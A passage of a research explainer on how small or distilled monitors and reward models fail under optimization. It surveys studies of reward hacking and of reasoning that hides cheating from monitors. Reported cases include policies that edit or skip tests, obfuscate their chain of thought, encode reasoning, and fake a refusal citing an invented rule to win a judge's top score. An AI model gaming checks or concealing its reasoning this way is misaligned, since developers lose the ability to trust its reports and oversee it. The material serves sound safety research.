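Real monitors rarely make independent errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest attempt at a coding task earns 0.4 on average, an undetected cheat earns 1, and a flag subtracts 2. One monitor misses 10% of cheats at random, so every kind of cheat earns −0.8 on average and training discourages them all. A second monitor misses every cheat placed under a comment about refactoring, initially 10% of cheats, and catches the rest. The cheats it misses earn 1 every time, and all others earn −1. Both monitors have 90% recall when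 training starts, but the second monitor's recall falls towards zero as the policy shifts towards cheats under these comments.

A distilled student resembles the second monitor, since it normally gives the same transcript the same score every time. The policy can exploit this consistency if it can learn what the missed cheats have in common. If they share no feature that the policy can learn, rewarding one of them also encourages similar cheats that the monitor catches, and the errors act much like noise. A simulated monitor that errs at random is therefore an easier test than a real student with the same recall.

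It also isn't enough for the errors to average to zero. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exactly right about outputs whose quality is below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre outputs in between, it adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so it is unbiased at every level of quality. But when the required score rises from 1 to 3, the average true quality of the outputs that pass falls from 0.74 to 0.34, because mediocre outputs with large positive errors outnumber the few excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues state that the average tends to 0 as the threshold keeps rising. Working through the example gives a limit of 1, the top of the mediocre range, but in either case further optimization can't select the excellent outputs. If the errors were instead independent of quality and came from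 a similarly thin-tailed distribution, average quality would rise without limit.

The tail of the error distribution also matters. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose an output's error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the starting policy. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average proxy score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats from the starting policy. Producing outputs with errors above a million once in 100,000 attempts also gains at least 10 points, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. By moving further into the tail, a policy can reach any average proxy score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its outputs stay the same and true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues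 call this catastrophic Goodhart and prove it is possible whenever the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which of two forms of the law applies. Further optimization is useless for the true goal in the weak form and harmful to it in the strong form.

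Heavy tails are probably not the main worry for distilled monitors. A monitor's score usually lies between 0 and 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, by scoring tens of thousands of random and model-written texts. Most distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. Patterned errors are harder to rule out, and a bounded score doesn't remove them. In the calculation where gap outputs rose from 1 in 10,000 to 69%, their advantage was only 1 point. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues observed.

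### How close the errors lie

None of these calculations shows where the gap outputs are. A geometric argument suggests that in high dimensions even a very small set of errors can lie close to almost every input. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* with an artificial task. They trained a network on 50 million points to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but a deliberate search that stayed on the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

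The reason is that a high-dimensional sphere has nearly all its surface close to any equator. Suppose that the errors form a cap around one pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them as far as possible from everything else. To cover even 1% of the surface, the cap must reach down almost to the equator, and so almost to the typical point. For an error rate $\mu$ in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most on the order of

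$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In 500 dimensions, this expression gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. Making the classifier 10,000 times more accurate only doubles the distance. The bound holds for any classifier, whatever its architecture or training. Gilmer and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to make networks more robust by distilling a large one into a smaller one, which later work showed to be ineffective.

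The proof assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that distance is measured in a straight line, but real data isn't spread that way. For images of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the data. A network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors lay at an average distance of 1.3 from the data. So the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be that close, and better training might move them away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robustness is impossible.

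The argument is weaker still for monitors that read text. Text is discrete, so it can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps, and changing one word can turn a cheat into honest code. The argument may suit activation probes better, because they read long lists of continuous numbers, though activations don't fill a sphere evenly either.

A policy's search is also limited by what it is likely to write, so an error one word away is out of reach if the policy would almost never write that word. Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for token sequences that the 7-billion-parameter reward model overrates. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of outputs would increase the KL divergence from the original policy by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.026. For a policy, the relevant distance to an error is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that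 the policy writes the output that triggers it. This distance was about 1,340 nats for that sequence, compared with 9.2 for an output that the policy already writes once in 10,000 attempts.

But the probability of an output can change during training. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning samples from the policy the previous step produced. Suppose an elaborate cheat starts with a probability of one in a billion. If training rewards a simpler version of it, the elaborate one may become common enough to appear in the samples and earn reward itself. If the policy came to produce only that cheat, its KL divergence from the starting policy would still be the full 20.7 nats, and a KL penalty measured from the starting policy would apply to all of it. Without such a penalty, the objective does not penalize distance from the starting policy.

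## Experiments in which a large reward model supervises a small one

Experiments with reward models give the most direct measurements of how quickly a real student's scores diverge from its teacher's under optimization, which theory can't determine. A large teacher judges pairs of answers, and a small student learns to reproduce those judgements. Researchers then optimize a policy against the student's score, called the proxy score, and track the teacher's score, called the gold score.

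This design isolates the gap between student and teacher because the same teacher labels the student's training data and provides the gold score. If the proxy score rises while the gold score falls, the cause can't be careless human labelling or disagreement about what makes a good answer. The teacher can also score many thousands of answers at every stage of optimization, which would be far too expensive with human judges. In ordinary training, a developer usually sees only the proxy score.

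### The original experiments

Later studies take this design from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Their teacher was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models on human preferences. Their students had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers used the teacher to score 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They kept 10,000 of the pairs to test the students.

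A student gives each answer a score $s$. By the usual formula for reward models, its estimate of the probability that the teacher prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}$$

and training raises the probability of the teacher's actual choice. The researchers then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each student in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 draws per prompt, and the other was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. Most runs had no KL penalty. Afterwards, the researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold score, so a gold score of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

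One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, a student with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it selected a description of a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and only averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. The teacher rated the pothole above the sponge, which looks like an error, but the experiment counts it as an improvement.

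### Two laws for the gold score

On average, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the average gold score $R$ as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The fitted curve depends on the method, with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each:

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
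|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$ | $R=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $d=\alpha/\beta$ | $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

The lower three rows follow from the first. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and substituting this distance into the law gives the peak score. ($\alpha/(2\beta)$ is the distance at the peak, although a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\ln d-\beta$, so the peak is where $\ln d=\alpha/\beta-1$.

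Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.2 for best-of-n (both values are invented). The gold score then peaks at 0.80 when $d=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and takes about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws, about 400 times as many, the KL divergence is 10 nats and the gold score falls to 0.53. If a better student lowers $\beta$ by a quarter, to 0.15, and $\alpha$ stays the same, the gold score peaks at 1.07 after about 3,300 draws, more than 20 times as many as before.

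The peak in reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to the coefficients, because its distance depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and raises the gold score there from 1.48 to 3.0. A developer who estimated the coefficients slightly wrong could therefore stop training far too early or far too late.

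Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data on up to 1,000 draws, about 6 nats, and the law then successfully predicted the gold scores at up to 60,000 draws. The true distances may be shorter, because the standard best-of-n formula gives only an upper bound. They did not test the law for reinforcement learning in a comparable way. That law also can't hold very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

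The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. At larger distances it kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$, faster than their fits predicted. A developer watching only that score would therefore see apparent steady progress both before and after the peak.

The safe KL limit also differs between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore needed far more KL divergence to raise or lower the gold score. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

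### What moves the peak

Larger students gave better results. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the student's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed and $\beta$ fell as the student grew. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, which would mean that a larger student handles unfamiliar answers better. Regressional Goodhart would instead show up as a proxy score that climbs faster than $\alpha$ alone predicts.

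*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with newer models and with LLM judges in place of reward models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict the scores. The researchers then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these students. Larger students again delayed the fall in the gold score and raised its peak. But by the end of training, every policy showed severe reward hacking, and most received the maximum score of 9 from their student.

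More labels helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, students of every size that Gao and colleagues tried did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same examples barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss on held-out pairs to 0.686, and four passes brought it to 0.684, but one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Above the threshold, larger students generally improved faster with more data. The threshold wasn't noticeably lower for them, which contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so the researchers warn that this result may be peculiar to their setup.

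Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher gold score. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. These results are weak evidence about how a small monitor would fare against a much more capable policy, because the experiments included only two policy sizes and neither policy was capable of deliberately exploiting its scorer.

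A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in either study. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the difference between the two scores. They caution that this result may depend on training settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter student, and the policy hacked the student at every strength.

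Retraining the student as the policy changes might do more. Gao and colleagues work out what would happen if a developer collected fresh labels and trained a new student in each of $k$ rounds. If each round covers a distance $d/k$ and the coefficients stay the same, the gains add up to

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d+\beta\ln k)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.6, $\beta$ at 0.2 and a total distance of 7.4, the formula predicts that four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.48 to about 3.5. The researchers did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large $k$ because the predicted score grows without limit.

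### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the number of labels. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one and use it to ask how far a developer should optimize against a student trained on $M$ comparisons.

Their theory starts with a large collection of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability $p$. This $p$ has a different meaning from the share of gap outputs in the earlier calculations. It stands for how much the candidate answers to different prompts overlap, and so for how well comparisons made on some prompts help with others. If the policy may move at most $K$ nats from its starting point, its average gain in gold score, $\Delta$,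 obeys

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof sets two separate limits. The first comes from the KL budget. The starting policy picks responses without any knowledge of their gold scores. A standard inequality restricts how far an average can shift when the distribution moves by at most $K$ nats. For any positive $t$, it gives

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

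The second limit comes from the labels. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are candidates for a new prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing an uncompared response gains nothing on average. Even a policy that knew the exact gold scores of the compared candidates could do no better than choose the one with the highest score. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above their mean. Replacing $N$ with $2pM + 1$ gives the second limit, where the added 1 allows for prompts that have no compared candidate.

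This ceiling applies however the developer trains the student. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that includes every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals the full ranking of that group. For a fixed $p$ and large budgets, the gain from these comparisons is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling.

Suppose that $p$ is 1% and the teacher makes 300,000 comparisons. Then $\ln(1+2pM)$ is 8.7, so KL divergence beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the ceiling of 4.2 standard deviations. With 3 million comparisons, the useful budget grows to 11.0 nats and the ceiling to 4.7. Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds only 2.3 nats to the useful budget, so the paper advises developers to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, 2.3 more nats correspond to ten times as many draws, so the advice is less restrictive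 than it sounds.

The theorem does not show that a larger budget does harm. In the construction that reaches the ceiling, the student's score for a response is the best possible estimate of its gold score given the labels, so the gold score levels off under excess optimization instead of falling. It falls after a peak only when the student makes worse estimates, as the students that Gao and colleagues measured did. The theory also treats responses as unrelated to each other, whereas a real student generalizes from one response to similar ones, which lets it learn more from each label but can also produce systematic errors. Since nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, the formula gives the budget's rate of growth but no absolute limit.

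To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the teacher and students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained ten versions of each student on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score each version reached.

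For the smallest student, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ plus a constant explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained 80.3% and a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%, so the returns to labelling clearly diminish fast. The exact form is less certain, because a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0% for the same student and the statistical test could not distinguish the two logarithmic curves. For the larger students with clean labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$, although it explained slightly less of the variation than for the smallest student (98.9% and 97.2%).

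The predicted curve still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation even when, in one condition, random noise changed about a third of the teacher's verdicts. In that condition, $\ln M$ fitted marginally better for the smallest student. The teacher's scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts that the researchers examined, so the fit doesn't seem to require normally distributed scores.

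These fits concern the height of the peak. The advice about the KL budget rests on the theorem, and a developer would still need the teacher's scores to find the peak. Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policy. They used best-of-n and simulated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by reweighting the 8,192 sampled responses. Reweighting can't produce an answer outside the sample, so it leaves out the gradual drift by which real training reaches outputs the starting policy almost never writes.

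### From ranking answers to flagging misbehaviour

A reward model compares the quality of answers, and even a small rise in its score can earn the policy more reward. A monitor's score often counts only as a flag or a pass, as with the LLM judges that Wong and colleagues tested, so making a cheat slightly less bad earns nothing unless the score crosses the threshold. Optimizing the proxy may therefore not improve the behaviour even at first, and the smooth laws with their single peak may not apply.

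Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied a task closer to this one. Small policies answered school arithmetic problems, and their reward was an LLM judge's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. The true answers served as the gold standard. When a 3-billion-parameter judge supervised a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. None of the twelve pairings of policy and judge produced a clear rise in accuracy before the exploitation began.

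Among Qwen judges, larger ones accepted fewer wrong answers. With the same small policy, judges with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters initially accepted 45%, 27% and 16% of wrong answers, and later in training they accepted 99%, 86% and 47%. But a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters came to accept 76%, and an OLMo judge with 7 billion came to accept 89%, so size alone is a poor guide to robustness.

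The judges in this study were prompted rather than distilled, and each pairing had only two to four runs. As a control, Wang also trained the policies directly on the true answers. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but produced no detectable gain in the smaller one, so the judge alone does not explain why the smaller policy failed to improve.

Misbehaviour is also much rarer than differences in quality. A student can learn from each of 100,000 comparisons which of two answers the teacher prefers, but if one transcript in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, 100,000 labelled transcripts contain only 100 examples of it. A developer therefore can't use a law stated in comparisons to work out how many transcripts to label for a monitor. The average gold score can also rise despite rare failures. Suppose that optimization improves 98% of outputs by 0.8 points and turns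 the other 2% into cheats that score 5 points lower than before. The average still rises by about 0.7 points.

The largest difference is that all the experiments with a large model as the teacher treat its verdict as correct by definition, so they measure the gap between student and teacher but not the teacher's own errors. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The second half of Liu and colleagues' study shows how much teacher error can matter.

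There, the students wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, and they were trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its scores. When policies were trained against such students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, their gold scores kept improving and rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. This result met the original design's standard for solving the problem.

The researchers read the outputs of one of these policies and found that it had learned to deceive the teacher. When asked for a 350-word essay on personal habits, it refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade the request. It then added text suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal and invented a rule against such essays. The teacher accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal 9 out of 9. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The judging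 prompt already warned against text written to win a high score, and revising the prompt several more times did not help.

The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred them to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

Ordinary tests of agreement did not predict which failure would occur, although Gao and colleagues had found weak support for the idea that students with equal loss on held-out data are equally robust. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student that scored directly reached 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter student that reasoned first reached 85.9. The policy exploited the first student's departures from the teacher, so the gold score fell. With the second student, it found errors that the teacher shared,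 so the gold score rose. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning students without the teacher's written reasoning, the gold score fell again. Copying the teacher's reasoning apparently made the student similar enough to the teacher for the policy to find the teacher's own mistakes.

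## Experiments that penalize what a monitor finds in the chain of thought

When a monitor reads a policy's chain of thought (CoT), it penalizes visible evidence of misbehaviour. The policy can avoid the penalty by behaving properly or by leaving the evidence out of its reasoning, and it doesn't need to find a mistake in the monitor to do either. Researchers call it CoT obfuscation when the policy keeps misbehaving but its reasoning stops showing it.

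With the invented rewards from the earlier coding example, a cheat earns −1 if the policy plans it openly in its reasoning and 1 if the reasoning shows no trace of it. An honest attempt earns 0.4 on average. Training therefore favours cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning over honest work, even if the monitor judges every text it reads as well as anyone could.

Removing the evidence from the chain of thought differs from exploiting the gap between student and teacher. Rechecking with the teacher corrects the verdict when the evidence is in the text and only the student misses it, but once the evidence is gone, the teacher would miss the cheat too, as would a perfect copy of it. Suppose every transcript contains reasoning about ordinary debugging, and nothing in that reasoning distinguishes the attempts that end in a cheat from the honest ones. To catch 30% of the cheats, a monitor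 that reads only the reasoning would also have to flag about 30% of the honest attempts.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) defines reasoning as faithful with respect to a behaviour if it contains all the information needed to predict that behaviour, and as legible if the monitor can use that information. If the teacher succeeds on a text where the student fails, the text was faithful but illegible to the student. If every available monitor fails, the information may be missing or may be in a form that none of them can read, and the developer can't easily tell which.

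### GPT-4o as a monitor of reasoning models

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI first measured how much seeing the reasoning helps a monitor. They prompted GPT-4o to look for cheating by a much more capable model, in the same family as o1 and o3-mini, that was still in training. The model in training had to add features to existing code so that all the tests passed. It found two cheats that worked almost everywhere: ending the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the testing framework skip them. Both left recognizable strings in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and use the results as the correct labels.

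| What GPT-4o read | Recall, early exit | Recall, skipped tests | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The precision figures are probably too low because the text search detected only these two cheats, so correct flags on other cheats counted as false alarms.

GPT-4o was a weaker programmer than the policy it monitored, and the even weaker GPT-4o-mini still caught some of the cheating, which is encouraging for small monitors. If the policy writes that it will skip the tests, the monitor only has to understand that sentence, whereas judging the code alone may require as much programming skill as the policy has. But this makes a small monitor's accuracy depend on the policy continuing to write such sentences.

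To find out whether it would, the researchers trained a less advanced policy in the same kind of coding environment. They let it edit the tests and the testing framework, although the prompt forbade this. A solution counted as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed at least one test after the researchers reversed the edits. GPT-4o now read only the reasoning, not the code, so that any change in its accuracy would come from the reasoning.

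Without a penalty, the policy cheated increasingly often as training went on and stated its plans more openly. The monitor's recall was close to 100% by about halfway through. In a separate run, the policy earned reward only if its solution passed the tests and its reasoning raised no flag. This policy produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalized one and cheated less overall, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to near zero. In one published example, the policy considers several ordinary causes for a failing test in its reasoning, then changes the test so that it passes regardless of what the code does. A developer who saw only the monitor's flags and the test results would have seen success on both measures.

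Baker and colleagues also used the monitor to filter finished solutions, drawing up to 32 and returning the first one it accepted. Early in training, this filter returned more genuine solutions from the penalized policy than from the unpenalized one, and no more cheats. About a quarter of the way through training, cheats began to pass the filter much more often for the penalized policy, while their rate stayed low for the unpenalized one. By the middle of training, the unpenalized policy often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts, but it cheated so often by then that returning nothing was often the right result.

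Stopping the penalized run at the quarter mark would have kept the early gain. The researchers knew where that point was only because they had built tasks where a program could detect the cheating. Ordinary training tasks have no such check, so OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong optimization pressure on the chain of thought and urges extreme caution even with light pressure.

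The near-zero recall applies to a monitor that could not see the policy's actions. Rewriting a test so that it always passes is easy to notice in the code. *A False Average* (2026) reports on monitors that read actions together with reasoning that had been made to look innocent. These monitors always caught an inserted command that deleted the tests. Among 25 real hacks with innocent-looking reasoning, they caught 20 of the 21 that touched the grader but gave low suspicion scores to all four that did not. Baker and colleagues add that complicated cheats may be much harder to carry out without writing the plan down, although they expect this obstacle to shrink as models improve.

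GPT-4o was also a prompted judge rather than a monitor distilled from a stronger model. A policy trained against a distilled monitor could earn reward by removing evidence or by exploiting cases where the monitor misses what its teacher would catch, so the experiment covers only part of what such a policy might learn. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that penalizing parts of the reasoning led models to continue the same reasoning in an encoded form. This is somewhat closer to a failure of legibility, because a monitor that could read the code would still have the evidence.

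### Penalties on the output can reach the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy's reasoning can become obfuscated even when training penalizes only its outputs and keeps the reasoning out of the reward. In such a setup, a distilled monitor that takes little compute could score every output during training, while a stronger held-out monitor reads the chain of thought without ever affecting the reward.

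The standard update in reinforcement learning explains why. Let $q$ be the prompt, $c$ the reasoning, $o$ the output and $\theta$ the policy's parameters. The reward $r(o)$ is the task reward minus a penalty that depends only on the output. Training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid q)\;+\;r(o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid c,q)\,\right]$$

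The term on the left changes the probability of the reasoning, and it contains $r(o)$, which includes the penalty. Suppose openly planned cheats lead to an incriminating output 80% of the time, and cheats after bland reasoning do so 20% of the time. If the penalty is 1, the average penalty is 0.8 for open planning and 0.2 for bland reasoning. Training therefore reinforces the bland reasoning, even though the reasoning itself was never scored. This effect is called conditional spillover because each output is conditioned on the reasoning before it.

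Parametric spillover arises from the term on the right, which makes incriminating outputs less likely by changing $\theta$. The same parameters also produce the reasoning, so a policy that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too.

To counter parametric spillover, a developer can train two models that share no parameters, one to write only the reasoning and another to write only the output. To counter conditional spillover, the developer can apply the output penalty only to the output tokens and give the reasoning tokens only the task reward, which removes the penalty from the left-hand term of the formula. Neither change addresses the other kind of spillover. Drori and colleagues report that their mitigations achieve a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than regular training.

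Early experiments by members of the same team suggest how large and how variable the effect is. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles. In one, the policy had to find the size of the largest island of 1s in a grid and submit it to a checking program. The researchers had shifted the correct answers by a random amount, so the policy could succeed only by reading the answer in the program's code or by altering the program.

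Penalizing the phrase "ground truth" in the outputs almost eliminated it from the reasoning as well. The policy still read the answer from a variable of that name, and its success rate did not fall. Splitting the policy into two models brought the phrase back to some extent in 5 of 10 runs. In another experiment, the phrase penalty was replaced with a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which saw the policy's explanations but not its commands or reasoning. The policy then mentioned reading the checking program less in both its explanations and its reasoning, and its success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty.

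Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected in a comment that the cheat needed little or no reasoning, that honest success was impossible, and that the judge never saw the incriminating command. He also suggested that the lower success rate might mean that obfuscating policies lose out to other policies, or that the penalty had reduced some of the bad behaviour. One of the researchers agreed with the caveats but reported a run four times as long, in which the judge's penalty score for the reasoning was 0.05, compared with about 0.13 in the shorter runs, and the success rate was 87%, compared with an average of 82.6%. This is only one run, but it weakens the idea that obfuscation must lower reward.

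### Obfuscation without any monitor in the reward

The task reward alone may be enough to produce uninformative reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models without a monitor, using rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task asked for an answer within a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked the policy to compare two responses that people liked equally, and rewarded it for preferring Gemini's response over Claude's. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some tests and failed others.

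By the end of training, the policies hacked the reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for control policies trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged 18% of the hacks. Policies wrote answers up to three times the permitted length after reasoning mainly about how to stay within the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few words.

Yan and Hewitt used two monitors of different strength, which helps to distinguish cases where the evidence is missing from cases where a weak monitor can't use it. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna raised their two monitoring scores, which run from 0 to 1, by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On the comparison task, the stronger monitor caught no more hacks because the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Even a distilled monitor that matched its teacher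 perfectly would have had almost no advantage over the weaker monitor on that task.

These results seem to conflict with the baseline run of Baker and colleagues, where a policy without a penalty described its cheating more and more openly. The tasks may explain the difference, since editing a testing framework takes several deliberate steps, while a model can write too much or favour one company's answers without any plan. Monitoring scores in Yan and Hewitt's experiments also stayed low as hacking increased, so there was no earlier period of open reasoning for training to remove.

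### Obfuscation on tasks outside the training

Yan and Hewitt also cite a 2026 finding that obfuscation learned from penalties on the output can carry over to unseen tasks. In that experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores or the user's opinion. The models were rewarded for following this information against their instructions, but penalized whenever a monitor found mention of doing so. Depending on the run, the monitor checked either the reasoning or the summary after it. The researchers trained the models on three such tasks, then tested them on a fourth and on medical questions where agreeing with the user could cause harm.

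On the new tasks, the policies kept following the leaked information, and in the clearest runs the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. This happened whether the penalty applied to the summary or to the reasoning. The effect was less consistent when the researchers removed the formatting that marked the leaked information during training. In that setting, the 8-billion-parameter model's obfuscation carried over to only some held-out tasks. None of the tasks required written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with cheats that require it.

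The finding suggests that developers may struggle to limit a penalty's effects to the domain where they apply it. A team that penalizes flagged reasoning in coding might wrongly assume that the monitor still works on medical advice, where the team applied no penalty. Retraining the student monitor on new teacher labels wouldn't fix this if the medical reasoning no longer contained anything for the teacher to flag.

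### What activation probes still detect

A policy's activations might reveal a cheat even when its chain of thought no longer does. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) tests this on open models. It first reproduces obfuscation by training policies with a joint reward for the task and for passing the monitor. It uses two environments: a set of basic programming problems, which the policy can solve honestly, and the island puzzle, where only hacking earns reward. Linear probes on the policy's activations, read at the positions where it writes its reasoning, kept a high recall after the policy had learned to fool the text monitor.

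The reproduction matters because outsiders can't examine the internal OpenAI models and infrastructure used in the original experiment. It suggests that obfuscation changed what the policies wrote more than what their activations represented. The same study found that hacking decoupled the activations during the reasoning from those during the answer, so a probe that works at one position may not work at the other. The reward in this experiment penalized the text, not the probe's score. If the probe were part of the reward, it would face optimization pressure too, and its recall here is little evidence of how well it would work under that pressure.

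*A False Average* applied the same technique to the monitor's activations instead of the policy's. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest solution, so guessing gives 0.5.

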